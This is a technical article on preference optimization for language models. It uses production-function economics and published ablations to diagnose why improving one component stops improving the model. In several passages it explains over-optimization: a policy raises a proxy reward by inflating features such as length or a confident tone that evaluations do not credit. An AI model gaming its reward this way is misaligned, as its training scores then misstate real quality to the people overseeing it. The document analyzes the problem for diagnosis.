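# Finding the bottleneck when better components stop improving preference-optimized language models

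## What are the parts of the pipeline, and what does a stall look like?

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between answers, rather than on single correct answers to imitate. Developers collect judgments, from people or other models, about which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The method suits qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. Its best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT.

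Preference optimization has several parts, and a recurring problem is that improving one part no longer improves the model. Knowing what each part does and which metric its builders track helps explain why.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. A base model, trained only to predict the next word of internet text, treats this message, like any other, as text to continue. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more quiz questions. Supervised fine-tuning fixes this by training the model to imitate example answers, about 10,000 of them in the InstructGPT recipe. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the "policy", so the fine-tuned model is called the starting policy when preference optimization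 begins.

Now the policy writes two responses to the panicking user. One is blunt: practice the slides, sleep, stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single run-through and then rest. A labeler picks the warmer one. The prompt, the two responses and the label together make a preference pair. (Another labeler might well pick the blunt one, so the labels carry some noise from the start.)

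A reward model turns many such pairs into a scoring function. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer that produces one number instead of a next word. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the loss as

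$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of preference pairs. The score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$ is $r_\phi(x,y)$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. If both responses get the same score, the predicted probability that $y_w$ is preferred is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If $y_w$ scores 2 higher than $y_l$, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13, compared with a loss of 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

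Because only differences count, the scores have no fixed zero. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's account of an open training recipe, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one reward model to score three public preference datasets. The preferred responses averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another, but the team warns against ranking the datasets by those numbers.

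Next comes policy training, which needs prompts but no labels. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in pursuit of

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

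$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy answers prompt $x$ with response $y$ ($\mathcal{D}$ now supplies only prompts). $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, usually the starting policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward text unlike the reward model's training data, where its scores are unreliable.

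This objective has an exact solution, and it is worth a look because it puts several parts of the pipeline on one line:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the warm response outscores the blunt one by 0.2. The best policy then multiplies the reference policy's odds of warm over blunt by $e^2$, about 7.4. At $\beta = 0.4$ the factor is only 1.65. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, it stays at zero, however highly the reward model would score it. Real training does worse than the formula because it can only reinforce responses that the policy samples.

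The last stage is evaluation on tests that are not used in training. A common measure for open-ended prompts is the win rate. Chang and colleagues use Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user prompts, and have another language model compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed older model. Other benchmarks measure accuracy in mathematics, code or instruction following.

The order above is the textbook one, but production teams seldom go through it only once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they keep revising the preference data, the evaluation prompts and the reward models. Recipes have also grown longer. In *Rufus-Air*, preference optimization is the last of eight stages, after fine-tuning and separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, so the policy it starts from is already heavily trained.

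### PPO, GRPO, DPO and best-of-N

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic optimizer for the objective above. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and subtracts the KL penalty from the score. A second network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward the response will receive. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its old value in one round.

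Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, $r_i$ is its score, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. The *DeepSeekMath* run used 64 responses per question, a KL coefficient of 0.04 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The group comparison has two side effects. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all responses in a group earn the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient apart from the KL term. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gap between scores. Chang and colleagues calculate that in a group of 16, a lone good response gets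 an advantage of 3.75 whether it beats the rest by 1.0 or by 0.1, so small grading errors can affect training as much as real successes. They removed the division from their search-agent stage for that reason.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues solve the exact solution above for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

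$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is $\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the change in the response's log-probability from the reference model. Training lowers the loss by increasing $h_\theta$ for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly affect the update most. DPO takes much less compute than PPO, but it learns only from responses already in the dataset, which may become less like the policy's own responses as training proceeds.

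Best-of-N samples N responses to a prompt from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward-model score, without training the policy. It requires N times as much generation for every answer, and it typically moves the output distribution much less than PPO does. It is also a convenient way to test reward models, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for this. Because the policy is frozen, two reward models choose among samples from the same source, so any difference in the results comes from how they rank those samples.

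### Four inputs and their yardsticks

The discussion below focuses on four inputs: reward accuracy, policy quality, the supply of prompts and preference pairs, and the optimizer settings. Ivison and colleagues divide the pipeline slightly differently, into preference data, algorithm, reward model and prompts, and use the same starting policy throughout.

Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks the same way as the labels. Random guessing scores 50%. Lambert and Calandra (2023) report in *The Alignment Ceiling* that accuracy on held-out pairs usually tops out at 60–75%, citing work from 2022, and they doubt that any model would reach 100% on so complex a task. Public test sets such as RewardBench let teams compare reward models on the same pairs. Accuracy measures only which of two responses the reward model scores higher, so a small margin counts the same as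 a large one.

Teams mostly report policy quality as the starting policy's benchmark scores. The 13-billion-parameter model that Ivison and colleagues started from averaged 56.8 across their evaluation categories. Such an average reflects what the policy usually does. It doesn't measure coverage, which is how much probability the policy already gives to good responses, including those it rarely produces. For problems with checkable answers, teams can gauge coverage with pass@K, which measures whether at least one of K samples is right.

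Prompts and preference pairs come with a count and a source, but a higher count doesn't always mean a better model. In the DPO runs of Ivison and colleagues, 60,908 machine-labeled pairs gave a better model than 158,530 human-labeled ones. Training on each dataset and comparing the resulting models is more informative than counting, but it takes more compute.

The optimizer settings include $\beta$, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of responses per prompt and the number of steps. These settings have no common scale, but teams can log the KL divergence a run has reached, which is more comparable across runs than $\beta$. The exact solution depends on the reward and $\beta$ only through their ratio, $r_\phi/\beta$, so doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two teams with the same $\beta$ but different reward models may therefore be applying quite different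 amounts of optimization pressure.

### Objective mismatch

Each part of this pipeline uses a different measure. Reward-model training lowers a loss on a fixed set of pairs, policy training raises the reward model's score minus a penalty, and evaluation counts wins or correct answers. Mathematically, improving one of these measures does not guarantee an improvement in the next. Lambert and Calandra call this objective mismatch and describe the three parts as "numerically decoupled".

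They locate the mismatch in three links. Between reward model and policy, the reward model learned from one collection of responses but has to score whatever the policy generates. Between reward model and evaluation, the labelers' choices may not match the uses on which the final model will be judged. They think the link between policy and evaluation contributes least to the mismatch, but it is where the mismatch is easiest to see, because the reward goes up and the benchmark score doesn't. DPO merges the reward model and the policy into one model, but that model is still judged by an evaluation that isn't part of its loss.

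*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper arguing that common practice assumes a correlation nobody had established. It does not measure how weak the correlation is, but later measurements give the concern some support. For example, Ivison and colleagues raised a reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8 by training it on more data, but the PPO-trained policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6.

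### Three shapes of a stall

To see a stall, a team has to plot at least two curves. One is the proxy reward, the score that training optimizes. The other should be the gold reward, the standard of quality that the proxy stands in for, but nobody can observe that directly in a chat model, so teams use evaluations instead. Chang and colleagues plot the reward on training prompts and, every five steps, the same reward model's score on held-out Arena-Hard prompts. They report win rates separately. The held-out score is still proxy reward because it comes from the same reward model. It can reveal that the policy has fitted its training prompts too closely, but not that the reward model is wrong.

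In the simplest stall, the proxy reward stays flat, which means the optimizer isn't finding higher-scoring responses. The reward model may give nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, leaving little to learn from. Or $\beta$ may be too high or the learning rate too low, in which case the KL divergence will also have barely changed. Or the policy may already be writing the highest-scoring responses it can reach.

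A proxy reward that keeps rising while evaluations stay flat is more misleading. The optimizer works, but it increases features that the reward model scores highly and the evaluation doesn't credit, such as extra length or a confident tone. This diagnosis depends on the choice of evaluation, though. In the final run of *Rufus-Air*, scores on the instruction-following test IFBench went from 80.0 to 80.7, and two mathematics benchmarks stayed level or dipped by about a point. Those results alone would have looked like a stall. Over the same stage, the Arena-Hard win rate, which reflects the sort of quality the stage was meant to improve, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

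In other runs, evaluations fall. In the typical case, as Lambert sketches it, they rise with the proxy reward, peak, and then decline as the reward keeps rising. This is over-optimization, and it is regular enough that researchers have fitted scaling laws to it. Evaluations can also fall when the proxy reward improves only a little. When Chang and colleagues trained on prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied and demanding dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They attributed this to a reward model that could not score such prompts reliably, but they based that explanation on experience and published no separate test of it. They kept the reward model, switched to 75,815 mostly short prompts from the older HH-RLHF dataset, and released the model from that run.

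## What does it mean for one part to hold back the rest?

If Chang and colleagues were right about HelpSteer3, harder prompts didn't help them because their reward model couldn't score the answers. Another team with a better reward model might have gained a lot from the same prompts. It is easy to claim that the value of one part depends on the state of another, but testing the claim is harder than it looks. Economists have terms for this kind of dependence.

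A production function gives the output that a producer can get from any combination of inputs. For preference optimization, the output $Q$ is the trained model's quality on some evaluation, and the inputs $z_1,\dots,z_4$ are reward accuracy, policy quality, the supply of prompts and preference pairs, and the optimizer settings. The marginal product of an input, $\partial Q/\partial z_i$, is the gain in $Q$ from a small increase in that input while the others stay fixed. Dividing it by the cost of the increase gives the gain per dollar, and the binding constraint is the input with the largest gain per dollar. If a team has balanced its spending perfectly, the gain per dollar is the same for every input, so progress may be slow even though no single input is the binding constraint.

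Two inputs are complements if improving one raises the marginal product of the other, like flour and ovens in a bakery. They are substitutes if improving one lowers the marginal product of the other, like butter and margarine.

### From the weakest link to the average

In the Leontief production function, output equals the smallest input:

$$Q = \min(z_1, z_2, z_3, z_4)$$

A factory with 100 bicycle frames and 120 wheels can build only 60 bicycles, and more frames won't change that. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, treat pretraining the same way. In their model, quality is the smaller of two terms, one that grows with the number of parameters and one that grows with the number of training tokens. They prove that a profit-maximizing firm would keep the two terms equal, since raising one above the other costs money without improving quality. They chose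 this form as a simplification, though, and in practice more of one input can usually make up for some of the shortage in another.

The Cobb–Douglas function multiplies the inputs instead. With equal weights,

$$Q = z_1^{1/4}\, z_2^{1/4}\, z_3^{1/4}\, z_4^{1/4}$$

A 1% increase in any input now raises output by about 0.25%, however much or little of the others there is.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function covers both cases and everything between them:

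$$Q = \Big(\tfrac14 z_1^{\rho} + \tfrac14 z_2^{\rho} + \tfrac14 z_3^{\rho} + \tfrac14 z_4^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

The exponent $\rho$ sets how well the inputs replace each other. The function is a plain average at $\rho = 1$, becomes Cobb–Douglas as $\rho$ approaches 0, and becomes Leontief as $\rho$ goes to minus infinity. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is $1/(1-\rho)$ here. It measures how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same.

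Suppose three inputs are at 1 and the fourth, the scarce one, is at 0.5.

| Form | $\rho$ | Elasticity | Starting output | Gain from doubling one abundant input | Gain from doubling the scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | infinite | 0.875 | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Cobb–Douglas | near 0 | 1 | 0.841 | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| CES | −4 | 0.2 | 0.677 | 1.3% | 47.6% |
| Leontief | minus infinity | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |

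In the CES row, raising the inputs to the power −4 gives 1, 1, 1 and 16. Their average is 4.75, so output is $4.75^{-1/4}$, or 0.677. The scarce input supplies 16 of the total of 19, so doubling an abundant input, which changes a 1 to 0.0625, has little effect. Even an unlimited amount of that input would raise output by only 1.4%. Doubling the scarce input changes the 16 to 1 and raises output to 1.

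### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Suppose a team with these inputs and an exponent of −4 doubles each input in turn, restoring it before testing the next. Three of the four tests each show a gain of 1.3%. If scores vary by 2% between identical training runs, the team can't distinguish that gain from zero and may well report that those three inputs don't matter. But once the scarce input has gone from 0.5 to 1, doubling any one of the three raises output by 6.9%. The tests measured the marginal products correctly, but the team would be wrong to assume they stay the same as the scarce input increases.

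The problem is worse when two inputs are scarce. If the four inputs are at 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, then under the Leontief form doubling either scarce input gains nothing, because the other is still at 0.5, while doubling both doubles output. A team testing one input at a time would see no gain from any of the four and might conclude that its model had reached a limit. At an exponent of −4 the effect is similar but weaker, with output rising 16% when either scarce input is doubled alone and 71% when both are.

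For the same reason, results from published ablations (experiments that change or remove one part) may not transfer to other pipelines. Two teams can run the same ablation competently and get opposite results if their pipelines have different bottlenecks.

### The cross difference

For any two improvements A and B, a two-by-two experiment gets around this. It needs four runs: one with neither improvement, one with each, and one with both. The cross difference is the gain from both minus the sum of the separate gains:

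$$\Delta = (Q_{AB} - Q_0) - (Q_A - Q_0) - (Q_B - Q_0) = Q_{AB} - Q_A - Q_B + Q_0$$

In the CES example, let A double an abundant input and B double the scarce one. The four outputs are 0.677, 0.686, 1 and 1.069, and the cross difference is about 0.06. It is positive, so the inputs are complements over this range. (Researchers have published enough runs to calculate a few cross differences for real pipelines.)

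But the sign of the cross difference can depend on the scale used for output. For example, a policy might beat a fixed opponent 80% of the time, with improvement A or B alone raising the win rate to 90% and both together raising it to 96%. In percentage points, the separate gains add up to 20 and the joint gain is 16, so the cross difference is −4 and the improvements look like substitutes. In log-odds, which under the Bradley–Terry model are the gaps in underlying score between the policy and its opponent, the separate gains are 0.81 each and the joint gain is 1.79. The cross difference is then +0.17, so the same improvements look like complements.

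Percentage points may suit someone who cares about the number of satisfied users, and log-odds may suit someone comparing models of very different strength. A small cross difference on a single scale is weak evidence. However, if an improvement does nothing or does harm before the other input improves, but helps afterward, the cross difference is positive on any scale where better models get higher numbers.

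The elasticity of substitution doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on which combinations of inputs give equal output, and relabeling the output doesn't change those combinations. Hao and Merrill define complements as inputs with an elasticity below 1. Inputs can have a positive cross difference without meeting this definition. Cobb–Douglas inputs have an elasticity of exactly 1, so Hao and Merrill would class them as substitutes, even though each one raises the marginal product of the others.

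The sign is also easy to get wrong when the output is a loss, where lower is better. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a theoretical paper, labels evaluation coverage and preference training as complements because alignment loss has a positive cross derivative in two shortfalls: the share of quality that evaluation misses and the model's failure to internalize preferences. But that inequality means that wider evaluation is worth *more* when preference training is poor, which makes the two substitutes by the definition above.

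### Other reasons for a plateau

Improving one input may stop helping because that input has diminishing returns, even when no other input is scarce. For example, if the loss is $1/\sqrt{z_1} + 1/\sqrt{z_2}$, the first term is 0.1 when $z_1$ is 100 and 0.01 when $z_1$ is 10,000. Raising $z_1$ further can lower the loss by at most 0.01, whatever happens to $z_2$. To distinguish diminishing returns from complementarity, one can improve the other input and repeat the test. The other input was holding the first one back if the first one's gain grows, but not if the gain is as small as before.

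A test near its ceiling can produce much the same pattern. A model that already answers 97 of 100 questions correctly can gain at most three points from any improvement or combination of improvements. This limits the joint gain most, so it can make complements look like substitutes, as in the win-rate example. The team can check for this easily by running the models it already has on a harder test.

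An input can also have a negative marginal product, meaning that more of it makes the model worse. The CES function can't represent this, since with positive weights its output rises with every input. Yet it seems to happen in preference optimization. In over-optimization, further training has a negative marginal product, and the slight drop that Ivison and colleagues saw after improving their reward model may be another case. Model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent plans with a learned model of its environment, offers a precedent. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that an environment model with better predictions can yield a worse policy, because it is trained for prediction and not control.

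A component can have a negative marginal product and still complement another component. For example, extra training steps may hurt under a weak reward model and help under a strong one. If so, the weak reward model causes the plateau in training steps, and a two-by-two experiment would show that the effect of extra steps changes sign, which no rescaling can remove.

### Where the analogy strains

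Reward accuracy doesn't come in countable units the way wheels and frames do. A reward model that is right 75% of the time cannot become twice as accurate, and one at 50% is useless rather than two-thirds as good. A team could count percentage points above chance, but the production function would depend on which unit the team chose. Accuracy is also an average over test pairs, so two reward models at 75% may fail on quite different prompts, and one set of failures may affect the policy much more than the other.

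Optimizer settings, such as the learning rate, fit the ingredient analogy worst because each has a best value, which may move when the other inputs change. If a team tunes these settings for its old reward model and keeps them for the new one, the comparison favors the old model and can hide a real improvement.

The inputs also depend on one another. The reward model is trained on preference pairs, so extra pairs raise its accuracy, and an experiment has to specify whether it holds the pairs or the accuracy fixed. Lambert describes a common assumption in data collection that the best pairs are "on-policy" for the previous checkpoint, meaning that the responses come from a recent version of the model in training. If that is right, the value of a dataset depends on the policy it is used to train.

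The most serious difficulty is that a reward model's accuracy depends on which policy wrote the responses it scores. Suppose it ranks 80% of pairs correctly when the responses come from an old, uneven policy. A better starting policy writes fewer obviously bad responses, so the remaining differences are subtler, and accuracy on its responses might be only 65%. Replacing the policy has then changed both the starting policy and the reward accuracy, even though the reward model is the same. The final model may barely improve, and the team may wrongly conclude that the starting policy doesn't matter. Training the policy causes the same shift more gradually.

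### Two estimates from elsewhere in machine learning

How strong is complementarity when researchers measure it? Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated a production function for fine-tuned image classifiers. They trained a vision model under 80 settings, with 2 to 500 classes, 13 to 1,300 images per class, and 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters. They then fitted the loss $L$ on new images to a sum of power laws in the amount of data $D$, training steps $T$ and model size $M$:

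$$L = C\left(\frac{A_D}{D^{a}} + \frac{A_T}{T^{b}} + \frac{A_M}{M^{c}} + G\right)$$

The other letters are constants that depend on the number of classes. The CES form was rejected because it would require inputs to be equally easy to substitute at every level of performance.

With 2 classes, the elasticity of substitution between data and training steps was 0.98, close to the Cobb–Douglas value of 1. It fell to 0.69 with 500 classes, and the fitted formula gives 0.67 for 1,000 classes, which is beyond the range of the experiments. The elasticity between steps and model size stayed between 0.68 and 0.75 throughout. As tasks got harder, extra steps became a weaker substitute for data.

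This is weaker evidence for complementarity than it looks. A sum of power laws with positive exponents always gives an elasticity below 1. For data and steps, it must lie between $1/(1+a)$ and $1/(1+b)$. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the formula guarantees some complementarity, so the experiments could only show how strong it was. The elasticity of 0.98 comes from a data exponent of 0.02 in the 2-class task, where extra data barely reduced the loss. They interpret it to mean that about 1% more data can make up for 1% fewer steps. But that exchange rate depends on the marginal products, and by their own figures for the same inputs, it would take about 2.3% more data.

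The formula also illustrates the scale problem. Its terms add, so the cross difference between any two inputs is zero when output is the loss. Taking the logarithm of the loss, which is also a common way to report results, makes the inputs complements but doesn't change the elasticity. Hao and Merrill calculate an elasticity of about 0.76 for the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 fit of language-model pretraining loss to model size and data, which has the same additive form.

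These elasticities are far from the 0.2 in the worked example. At an elasticity of 0.7, doubling an abundant input in that example would give a 15% gain, and doubling the scarce one would give 21%. A team would still do best to work on the scarce input, but improving the others would also help. The classifier results also include a plateau that can occur without another input being scarce. On the 500-class task, 1% more training steps raised performance (here the share of human work time saved) by 0.54% in a small setup. In a setup with 4 times the data, 5 times the steps and 20 times the parameters, the gain was 0.11%.

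In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and got opposite answers from the same dataset. The data cover 27 firm-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose relative to the price of compute, so if firms responded by using much more compute per employee, labor and compute must be easy to substitute.

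With raw compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then divided research compute by the compute used to train the firm's models, because a useful experiment needs more compute as the largest models grow. This new input is roughly the number of experiments a firm can run at full scale, and it gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the Leontief case.

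Neither estimate deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every firm and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

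Still, the reversal is a useful warning for preference optimization, where researchers must also choose how to measure reward accuracy. They can measure it on a fixed set of old pairs, which is like measuring raw compute, or on the current policy's responses, which is more like counting full-scale experiments because the same reward model becomes less accurate on those responses as the policy improves. Reward accuracy and the other components could easily look like substitutes under one measure and complements under the other.

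### Has anyone estimated this for preference optimization?

No published CES estimate for preference optimization seems to exist, although this is hard to confirm. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists the basic questions as open, including which functional form data should take and whether its relationship to other inputs differs between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes the closest thing to a joint estimate, a law in which the gain in gold reward follows the square root of a minimum over two inputs, but it tests the law without training any policies.

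One partial theoretical result is a rule in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) for dividing a sampling budget between prompts and responses per prompt. If every response uses the same amount of the budget and prompts use none, sampling error is smallest with one response per prompt. The rule covers only that error, though. GRPO needs more than one response per prompt because it compares responses to the same prompt.

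*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) may have the most suitable data. Its more than 1,000 training runs divide budgets of up to 20,000 examples between demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs for DPO. The paper presents the results as curves and practical advice rather than a fitted production function, but the runs provide much of the data needed to fit one. For instance, 5,000 examples split evenly and 10,000 examples with one quarter as demonstrations both include 2,500 demonstrations, so comparing them isolates the effect of extra preference pairs.

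In one of their comparisons, covering summarization, helpfulness and school mathematics, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations. The smaller set had 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs. The larger set had more of both, with 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. Past the first thousand or so, additional demonstrations must have added almost nothing, or even done harm that the extra pairs offset.

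DPO applied directly to a base model gave only modest gains in mathematics, even with 10,000 preference pairs. Moving less than 10% of the budget to demonstrations improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 15–20%. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to format, because the base model often answered without showing its working, and a few demonstrations taught it to write out steps that DPO could then refine. The improvement may reflect complementarity, or the demonstrations might have produced most of it by themselves. Calculating the cross difference would settle this, but it requires the score of a model trained on the same 1,000 or so demonstrations and no preference pairs.

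## What happened when several parts of one pipeline were varied?

Calculating a cross difference requires four runs that differ in only two inputs, and most papers on preference optimization don't include such runs. Three studies from 2024 varied several inputs of one pipeline, with policies of 7 to 200 billion parameters, and two of them published enough scores to fill two-by-two tables. The models are now old, and most of the scores seem to come from single training runs. Even so, the results give little support to the simplest hypothesis, that every part of the pipeline complements every other.

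### One hundred pairings

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built ten starting policies and ten reward models from the 7B version of Llama 2 and ran PPO on every pairing. All their data came from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. The starting policies had been trained to imitate between 0 and 10,000 example answers, and the reward models had been trained on between 0 and 100,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 graded each policy's answers to 1,000 test questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

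Better reward models and better starting policies both led to better final policies up to a threshold, beyond which improving either one made no difference.

In a Leontief function with only these two inputs, a team can always leave a plateau by improving both at once. That doesn't seem to have worked here, because the plateau appeared among the five best reward models and the five best policies. Either both inputs had reached diminishing returns or something else was scarce. Candidates include the base model, the prompts and the short training (200 PPO steps with a batch size of 32), which were the same in all the runs.

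Lu and colleagues suspected that the reward model couldn't judge what the policy wrote. They first checked that the PPO prompts themselves weren't the trouble. On those prompts the reward model could still tell reference answers from worse ones, and the policy kept 96% of its usual quality. They then took 1,000 of the prompts, collected answers from their best and fifth-best policies, and asked annotators with computer science expertise to choose between the two without knowing which policy wrote which. Their best reward model disagreed with the annotators on about 40% of the pairs, when guessing would give 50%. (The abstract has 35%, but an appendix lists an agreement rate of 60.5%, which supports the higher figure.)

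The same appendix repeats the comparison with larger versions of Llama 2. Agreement was 60.7% at 13B and 60.4% at 70B, from which Lu and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't remove the problem. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 70B model was hardly a better reward model than the 7B. On ordinary test pairs, reward accuracy rose only from 66.1% at 7B to 67.6% at 70B (assuming that the table has two column headings swapped, as the units suggest). The 7B model was already mediocre on ordinary pairs, and its accuracy was less than six points lower on the policies' own answers, at 60.5%. Some of that drop may come from inconsistent annotators.

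### What SEAM measures

To test whether these misjudgments did any harm, Lu and colleagues removed the prompts on which the reward model and the annotators disagreed, then trained again. The final policy improved by a statistically significant margin over three random seeds. But this filter requires human labels, so they designed an automatic score called SEAM, after the "seamlessness" between the policy and the reward model.

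For each prompt $x$ with a known good answer $y_w$, they assemble a set $\mathcal{X}$ of worse answers and compute

$$\mathrm{SEAM}(x) = \sum_{y\in\mathcal{X}} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\varepsilon(x,y), \qquad \varepsilon(x,y) = \max\{\,r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y_w),\; 0\,\}$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is zero if the reward model correctly scores the worse answer below the good one, and otherwise it is the size of the mistake. The formula weights each mistake by the probability that the starting policy would write that answer. Despite the name, a high score is a bad sign, because it means the policy is likely to write answers the reward model overrates.

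In practice the sign is reversed. The probability of a whole response shrinks rapidly with its length, so Lu and colleagues use the log-probability divided by the length instead. This value is negative, so SEAM is zero or negative, and larger mistakes lower it further. The prompts to remove are therefore those with the *lowest* scores.

Taking the logarithm gives more weight to answers the policy is less likely to write, which looks unintended. Suppose the reward model overrates two answers by 1 point each, and their length-adjusted log-probabilities are −1.8 and −9.3. The original formula gives the first answer far more weight because the policy is much more likely to write it. In the computed score, the first contributes −1.8 and the second −9.3, so the second counts about five times as much.

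Those two values are realistic. Lu and colleagues tried three sources of worse answers: 30 that GPT-4 wrote for each question, 30 good answers to similar but different questions, and 30 adversarial edits designed to fool the reward model. The adversarial edits had log-probabilities between −9.2 and −9.9, compared with −1.8 and −3.1 for the other two sources. Filtering worked worst with the adversarial edits and best with the GPT-4 answers. The log-probabilities may vary little within a single source. SEAM would then mostly sort prompts by how badly the reward model misjudges them, which could explain why it works despite the reversed weighting.

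Dropping the lowest-scoring 20% of prompts improved the final policy by 4.5%, whereas dropping a random 20% made no significant difference. The gain peaked when about 40% of prompts were dropped, then declined as useful prompts were removed too. Instead of deleting the low-scoring prompts, using them to create extra training data for both models beat standard augmentation by 4%.

With the GPT-4 version of the filter, better reward models and better policies kept improving the final model for longer before reaching a plateau. Cleaner prompts therefore made improvements in the other two inputs more useful, so the prompts were at least part of the bottleneck.

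The filter may depend less on the particular pairing than its name implies, though. The lowest-scoring 20% of prompts for the best pairing overlapped by 72% with those for the third-best pairing and by 64% with those for the fifth-best. Unrelated selections would overlap by 20%. Most of the low-scoring prompts scored low for all the models tested, perhaps because their answers are hard to judge.

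### One change at a time on a 13B policy

Ivison and colleagues changed preference data, algorithm, reward model and prompts in turn, and ranked them in that order of importance. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets. Using PPO instead of DPO added 0.7 points on average, but a PPO run took three days, compared with nine hours for DPO. Replacing a 13B reward model with a 70B one added 0.6 points. Changing the prompts to include more mathematics and code lowered the average by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

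A ranking like this depends on which options are compared. The lowest average, 51.5, comes from training on votes that visitors to the Chatbot Arena website cast in 2024, which lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Without the two Chatbot Arena datasets, the lowest average is 56.2 and the range is roughly half as large, but preference data still ranks first.

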